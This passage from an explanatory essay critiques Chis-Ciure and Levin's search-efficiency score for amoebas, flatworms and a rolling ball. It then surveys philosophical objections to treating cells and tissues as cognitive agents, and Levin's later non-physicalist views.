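A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each extra point means it is ten times more efficient.

Their first example is an amoeba following a chemical trail for 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They use measurements of how amoebas wander without a trail to estimate that blind search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, and they put the real journey at about 100 seconds. The ratio of the two times is 150 to 200, which gives a K of 2.2 to 2.3. A different standard formula for random walks would halve the ratio and lower K by 0.3.

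The 100 seconds looks too short. According to another passage in the paper, the amoeba extends a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If it advances one bulge at a time, the trip takes about 500 seconds and K falls to roughly 1.5, though the amoeba still easily beats chance.

The second example is a 2019 experiment in which Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept planarian flatworms in barium chloride, a poison that blocks the potassium channels cells need to control their voltage. Within three days, about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. They stayed in the barium, and by day 37 they had grown new heads that could tolerate it. After 30 days in fresh water the tolerance was gone, and a second dose destroyed their heads within a day. About 2,700 gene transcripts, 2% of the total, differed in the adapted heads. A newer paper from the group, *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration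 Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, examines how cells find a workable response among so many possible ones.

To calculate a score, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to change exactly ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, so K is about 21, meaning that the worm was roughly 10²¹ times faster than a search through every combination.

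They call this estimate very conservative, but nobody has measured how many genes the worm needs to change, and almost everything depends on that number. Here is the same calculation with other guesses:

| Genes that must change | Time for the blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 5 | 40 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 20 | 5.5 × 10⁴² years | 44 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would do barely better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million worked, K would drop by 6. The experiment is impressive even without the score, since these worms have probably never encountered barium before. But cells may have a general way of adjusting their channels whenever their voltage drifts, in which case they never had to search through billions of combinations.

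### What a rolling ball would score

Levin and Dennett used a ball on a hill as their example of something without goals, so it makes a good test of the measure. If we divide the side of a valley into 200 equal steps, a ball released at the top takes 200 steps to reach the bottom. A blind search that moves up or down at random, turning back at the top, takes 200 × 200 = 40,000 steps on average, so the ball scores 2.3, as much as the amoeba. If we divide the same slope into 1,000 steps, the ball scores 3.

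Chis-Ciure and Levin could object that the blind search should be subject to the same constraints as the thing it is compared with. If gravity is a constraint, the blind search can't go uphill either, and the ball scores 0. That seems right for the ball, but the same reasoning applies to the worm. If the chemistry of its cells rules out most gene combinations from the start, one could count that chemistry as a constraint, and most of the worm's 21 points would disappear. The formula doesn't specify what counts as a constraint and what counts as the organism's own skill. Chis-Ciure and Levin do say that a score is only as good as its model of blind search, and they see it as a virtue that researchers have to state their assumptions to calculate K.

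They also hope to use K to compare very different creatures, but the assumptions undermine those comparisons most. Two organisms with the same task and the same blind search can be compared safely, but the blind search then cancels out, and the difference in K depends only on how long each organism took. Comparing their times directly would work as well. Nothing cancels between an amoeba and a flatworm, so the gap between 2 and 21 mostly reflects how the two tasks were set up.

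Chis-Ciure and Levin end by asking what they have measured, if it isn't cognition. For the ball, the answer is rolling downhill. Their definition of intelligence is more demanding than their formula, because it requires reaching a goal despite unforeseen obstacles. *Bioelectric networks*, another of Levin's papers, applies that idea to the tadpoles, whose organs reach the right places from many starting positions where a less competent navigator would get stuck, as a ball does behind the first ridge. Researchers could put obstacles in the way of an amoeba or a regenerating worm and record how often it still reaches its goal. This would distinguish it from the ball without anyone having to guess how long a blind search would take.

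## Objections to calling cells agents, and the replies

The few direct replies to the essay are mostly short commentaries. The more detailed objections are to Levin's wider programme or to the general idea of cognition without brains.

### Responses to the essay itself

One reader on Peaceful Science, a forum about science and faith, called Levin and Dennett's essay "mostly a nice lay summary" of competence without comprehension. The comments under *The beginnings of purpose* are more critical. One reader found it telling that Levin and Dennett never define "goal". Another defined a goal as whatever property of a system tends to move it, or its surroundings, towards a particular state other than equilibrium, and admitted that whirlpools would then have goals.

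The complaint is fair, but Levin could have replied that his cybernetic definition excludes whirlpools, because they don't detect how far they are from any goal. The definition still includes thermostats, and Levin accepts that.

The blog's author thought that talk of purpose was fine with an occasional reminder that it is metaphorical, such as quotation marks around "want", and saw no harm in the reminder. On this view, people project purposes onto cells, which aren't really agents. Levin and Dennett think the reminder does do harm, because it discourages biologists from pursuing the idea in the laboratory, but they would need to show that it has discouraged someone.

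The intelligent-design site Mind Matters took the essay to mean that humans have the same basic sort of cognition as cells, only more complex. That is roughly right. In a piece on the science writer Philip Ball, Mind Matters (2020) added that science cannot explain why living things strive to go on living while rocks do nothing to avoid becoming sand. Natural selection explains how the striving spread, since organisms that failed to look after themselves left fewer descendants, but not how the first organisms arose.

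*Between Teleophilia and Teleophobia* (Schaetzle and Hendlin, 2021) is a commentary on the biologist Denis Noble, who puts the organism rather than the gene at the centre of evolution. It takes the word "teleophobia" from Levin and Dennett's essay and adds "teleophilia" for the tendency to attribute goals. It also finds a good example of teleophobia in Ernst Mayr, an influential critic of teleology, who said late in life that he had ignored purposive activities in his early work because "it bothered me".

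Despite their title, Schaetzle and Hendlin side with the teleophiles and give no test for when someone has gone too far. They also report Noble's view that only organisms and groups of organisms have agency. That view would exclude the tissues Levin works on.

### Can a flatworm be wrong about its heads?

The philosopher Fred Adams objected in 2018 to the wider movement that attributes cognition to plants and cells. Ortin reports in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams compared plants to garage doors. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary, his objection is that people who say cells learn, remember and decide have loosened the meaning of those words. For Adams, cognition requires internal states that represent things and can be false. These states must also represent a thing under one aspect rather than another. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without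 believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus.

Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with the example of a one-headed flatworm that is set to grow two heads. They argue that its voltage pattern represents something other than its present body, and that cells can misread such patterns and build the wrong thing.

This is some evidence that the pattern is about something. It is weaker evidence that the pattern can be false, because the pattern works like an instruction. An empty cupboard doesn't make a shopping list mistaken, and a worm that grows two heads has done what the pattern specified. A better case would be a wound that "believes" there is no head at the other end of the body when there is one. Nogi and Levin's idea about blocked gap junctions comes close, but a wound that receives no signal lacks information rather than having false information.

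The case for cells is weakest on the requirement about aspects. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that voltage patterns are arbitrary signs, which lead to a head only because cells interpret them that way. But a sign can be arbitrary without presenting its object under an aspect. For example, a red light means "stop" by convention, but that doesn't give the traffic signal a point of view.

The reply doesn't meet Adams's standard. This is a bigger problem for the word "cognition" in the essay's title than for "agent", since Levin and Dennett never claimed that cells understand anything. Dennett would also have rejected the standard, because the intentional stance doesn't require a particular kind of inner state.

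Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, dispute Adams's description of the organisms. They deny that plants respond only to the here and now in a hardwired way, and conclude that plants are literally cognitive agents. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests that viewing organisms as cognitive may be more useful for guiding research on particular abilities than for settling which creatures are cognitive. Lee's suggestion is close to the test Levin proposed in 2019.

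### Is a flatworm's memory the same thing as a mouse's?

In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2022) draws her objection from comparative biology, arguing that scientists should classify cognitive abilities by descent, as biologists do with body parts. A bat's wing and a human arm are versions of one inherited structure, though they do different jobs. It would be a mistake to treat a bat's wing and a fly's wing as one trait because both are used for flight, since they evolved separately.

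Chis-Ciure and Levin take this as a charge of "freewheeling" attribution. The objection is that if a function such as memory evolves together with the structures that carry it out, researchers can't separate it from animals with brains and attribute it to a flatworm's skin. They reply that nobody observes another mind directly, whether in a person or a tissue, and that researchers infer a system's goals from how it solves problems. On their view, calling something cognitive means claiming that certain tools, from cybernetics to psychoanalysis, work on it. Such claims are relative to the observer and must be justified by the discoveries they lead to.

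This explains how Levin uses the words, but it doesn't answer Figdor's question. Using "memory" for both flatworms and mice might help researchers even if the two kinds of memory are as unrelated as the two wings. But researchers could then wrongly expect a finding about one to hold for the other.

Levin has a better reply in his earlier work, where he argued that neurons use ion channels inherited from much older cells. This is a claim about descent, which is the kind of evidence Figdor asks for. Biologists could investigate it, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because separately evolved abilities can share old parts.

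Figdor has since left more room for Levin's approach. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2024) describes human, cybernetic and phylogenetic ways of thinking about cognition and says each supports a valid research programme. Levin's work fits the cybernetic one fairly well. Figdor leaves open how the three will eventually relate to each other.

### "Why TAME is lame"

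Levin calls his wider framework TAME, for Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* quotes him describing it as a way of "detecting, understanding, and communicating with cognition in unconventional substrates". In May 2024 the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger attacked it in a blog post, "Why TAME is lame".

The philosopher Matthew Segall replied at once in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024). He took Jaeger's basic criticism to be that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. A participant in the forum thread *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity* emphasised a different charge, that Levin uses a "motte and bailey" strategy, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under challenge. Here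 the bold claim is that cells have minds. According to this participant, Jaeger thinks that Levin, when pressed for an explanation, falls back on describing cells as little computers running software. Jaeger reportedly calls the framework "vacuous" because it relabels ordinary control loops as intelligence.

Segall shared some of these concerns but thought the personal attacks unnecessary. He considered the bioelectric thesis worth testing further. He defended Levin as a self-acknowledged instrumentalist who attributes mind to a system only where this helps predict experimental results, and who says little about metaphysics in print.

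If, as that defence holds, Levin only ever meant that talk of minds is useful, he didn't retreat from a bold claim, but he also hasn't shown that cells have minds. The defence has also become less convincing, since by 2026 Levin was publishing metaphysics under his own name. Still, "vacuous" seems too strong. A new label has some content if it leads people to run different experiments, and the flatworm work provides at least mixed evidence that this one does.

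### Agents because they are alive

Jaeger agrees that cells are agents but disagrees with Levin about what makes them so. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compared living systems with algorithms and concluded that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care* gives his reason, which is that living beings, from single cells up, must continuously regenerate themselves and judge what matters for staying alive.

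Soto and Sonnenschein, also at Tufts, defend a similar position in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025). They define an agent as something that keeps itself going and changes its surroundings for its own benefit, according to its own norms. It must anticipate outcomes, choose among options and be able to fail. They conclude that only cells, with or without a nucleus, can express minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which can do nothing without a host, and ecosystems, which contain agents but aren't agents themselves.

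The critics add two conditions that Levin and Dennett explicitly reject. First, an organism has to come from earlier organisms, whereas a flame can start by itself. Second, an organism's functions are inseparable from the materials it is made of, so the distinction between software and hardware doesn't apply to it. Levin and Dennett recommend looking past "irrelevant details of the materials or backstory" to the size of a system's goals.

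The condition about materials looks too strong. Surgeons replace heart valves with mechanical ones, which do the same job in a different material. Soto and Sonnenschein could answer that living tissue maintains itself and the replacement doesn't. But that would make self-maintenance the relevant condition, and they would need a further argument to show that only the familiar materials can achieve it. Nonliving agents may be possible even though every agent known so far is alive.

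Soto and Sonnenschein's account does explain why success or failure matters to the system itself, which the intentional stance does not. A chess computer, for example, is not harmed when it loses a game. Levin and Dennett rely on this difference when they distinguish a cell from a thermostat by its self-preservation, so their position is closer to Soto and Sonnenschein's than their remark about materials suggests.

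The two sides disagree about tissues. A bacterium feeds itself and reproduces, while a regenerating limb depends on the rest of the animal. Under Soto and Sonnenschein's criteria, it isn't clear that the limb would count as an agent, however reliably it reaches its normal shape. Levin most needs to answer this objection because his position requires groups of cells to have goals of their own. The feedback definition would count the limb as an agent, but it would also count the thermostat as one.

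### Where biologists now stand

Biologists are still divided about agency in general. A 2023 report from the Templeton Foundation discusses a famous film of a white blood cell apparently chasing a bacterium, and notes that most modern biologists see no need to invoke agency. Philip Ball's July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Is Life Just Different?*, describes a more active debate.

The philosopher Samir Okasha told Ball that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always recognised. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne went further in 2025 and called agency "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco accepts that organisms are goal-directed, because natural selection made them so. He thinks the claim that they devise their own goals can't be tested unless they can report on their mental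 states. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticised, replied that she uses "agency" to mean a physical capacity for self-regulation, with no conscious desire involved, and that the claim can be tested.

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist who believes that all organisms act for reasons, agreed that the key question is what biologists gain from the concept that they can't get without it. His colleague Henry Potter wants ways to measure agency, and Chis-Ciure and Levin's search score is one attempt. Ball was cautiously optimistic.

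In October, *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology* (Svensson, 2026) presented the evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson's new journal article against both concepts. After reading Ball's essay, Svensson called agency redundant in *Agency in evolutionary biology* (Svensson, 2026). He noted that some of its proponents use the eye to question the power of natural selection, as creationists have done.

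Much of this dispute is about evolution, and some of it doesn't apply to the 2020 essay. Levin and Dennett credit natural selection with building goal-directed mechanisms, so their argument doesn't require cells to invent their own goals. But Okasha also distinguishes organisms that are agents from organisms that merely act as if they were, and the essay's argument depends on rejecting that distinction.

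### Metaphor, useful stance or literal truth?

Levin and Dennett recommend treating cells as agents because doing so is useful, but they also deny that cells' goals are only "as if" goals. The usefulness of treating cells as agents doesn't obviously show that their goals are real. Sailors have long navigated well by treating the stars as points on a turning sphere, even though no such sphere exists.

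Dennett's idea of real patterns connects the two claims, because he thought human beliefs and goals were also real only as patterns. The essay is consistent on that view, but its conclusion is less startling than it sounds. On the same view, cells really have goals because having a goal, even for a person, only means showing the right sort of pattern. Readers who think their own goals are something more can accept the pattern in cells and still say that cells only act as if they had goals.

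Levin's second Aeon essay, *Modular cognition* (2022), written with the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, treats the intelligence of cells as a serious hypothesis and no longer as a metaphor. This claim is stronger than a stance, but also more open to objection, because it could be false and not merely unhelpful.

Levin sounded more like an instrumentalist again in Noema in 2025, where he rejected the belief that we can "objectively and uniquely nail down what something is" and argued that different jobs call for seeing different amounts of mind in the same thing. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) discuss the old dispute between mechanists, who explain organisms as machines, and organicists, who think that this leaves out what is distinctive about life. They point out that cells do many things that seem unlike the behaviour of machines, but do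 them through ordinary biochemical and electrical events. They want an account of cognition that doesn't make biologists choose between mechanism and agency.

Making the two descriptions relative to an observer works well if they are tools. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that cells literally have goals, because if a description is true only relative to one observer, another observer can do without it. Dennett avoided this problem by holding that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Levin could say the same, but his reply to Figdor emphasizes the observer.

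Dennett died in April 2024, and Levin has since adopted a view that Dennett would hardly have accepted. In *Ingressing Minds* (2026), Levin argues for non-physicalist models of mind. He proposes that patterns in a non-physical space, on the same spectrum as mathematical truths, shape living things and machines, and that some of these patterns are kinds of minds. His main motive is still to explain where engineered organisms get their abilities. According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), he wrote that none of his many unpopular positions had met with more pushback than this one.

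In conversation with Segall, Levin had illustrated the idea with a triangle. If evolution needs a particular triangle and has found two of its angles, it need not search for the third, because the angles must add up to 180 degrees. Nathan Sweet, a commenter on Segall's post, accepted the geometry but asked what the non-physical space adds to it. If an engineer said that a bridge-designing algorithm searches a realm of eternal bridges, we would want to know whether the claim changed any prediction about which bridges it finds. Levin has long said that useful experiments should decide such questions, and in the 2026 paper he sketches a research programme that he says has already begun. Nothing in the 2020 essay depends on the programme's results.
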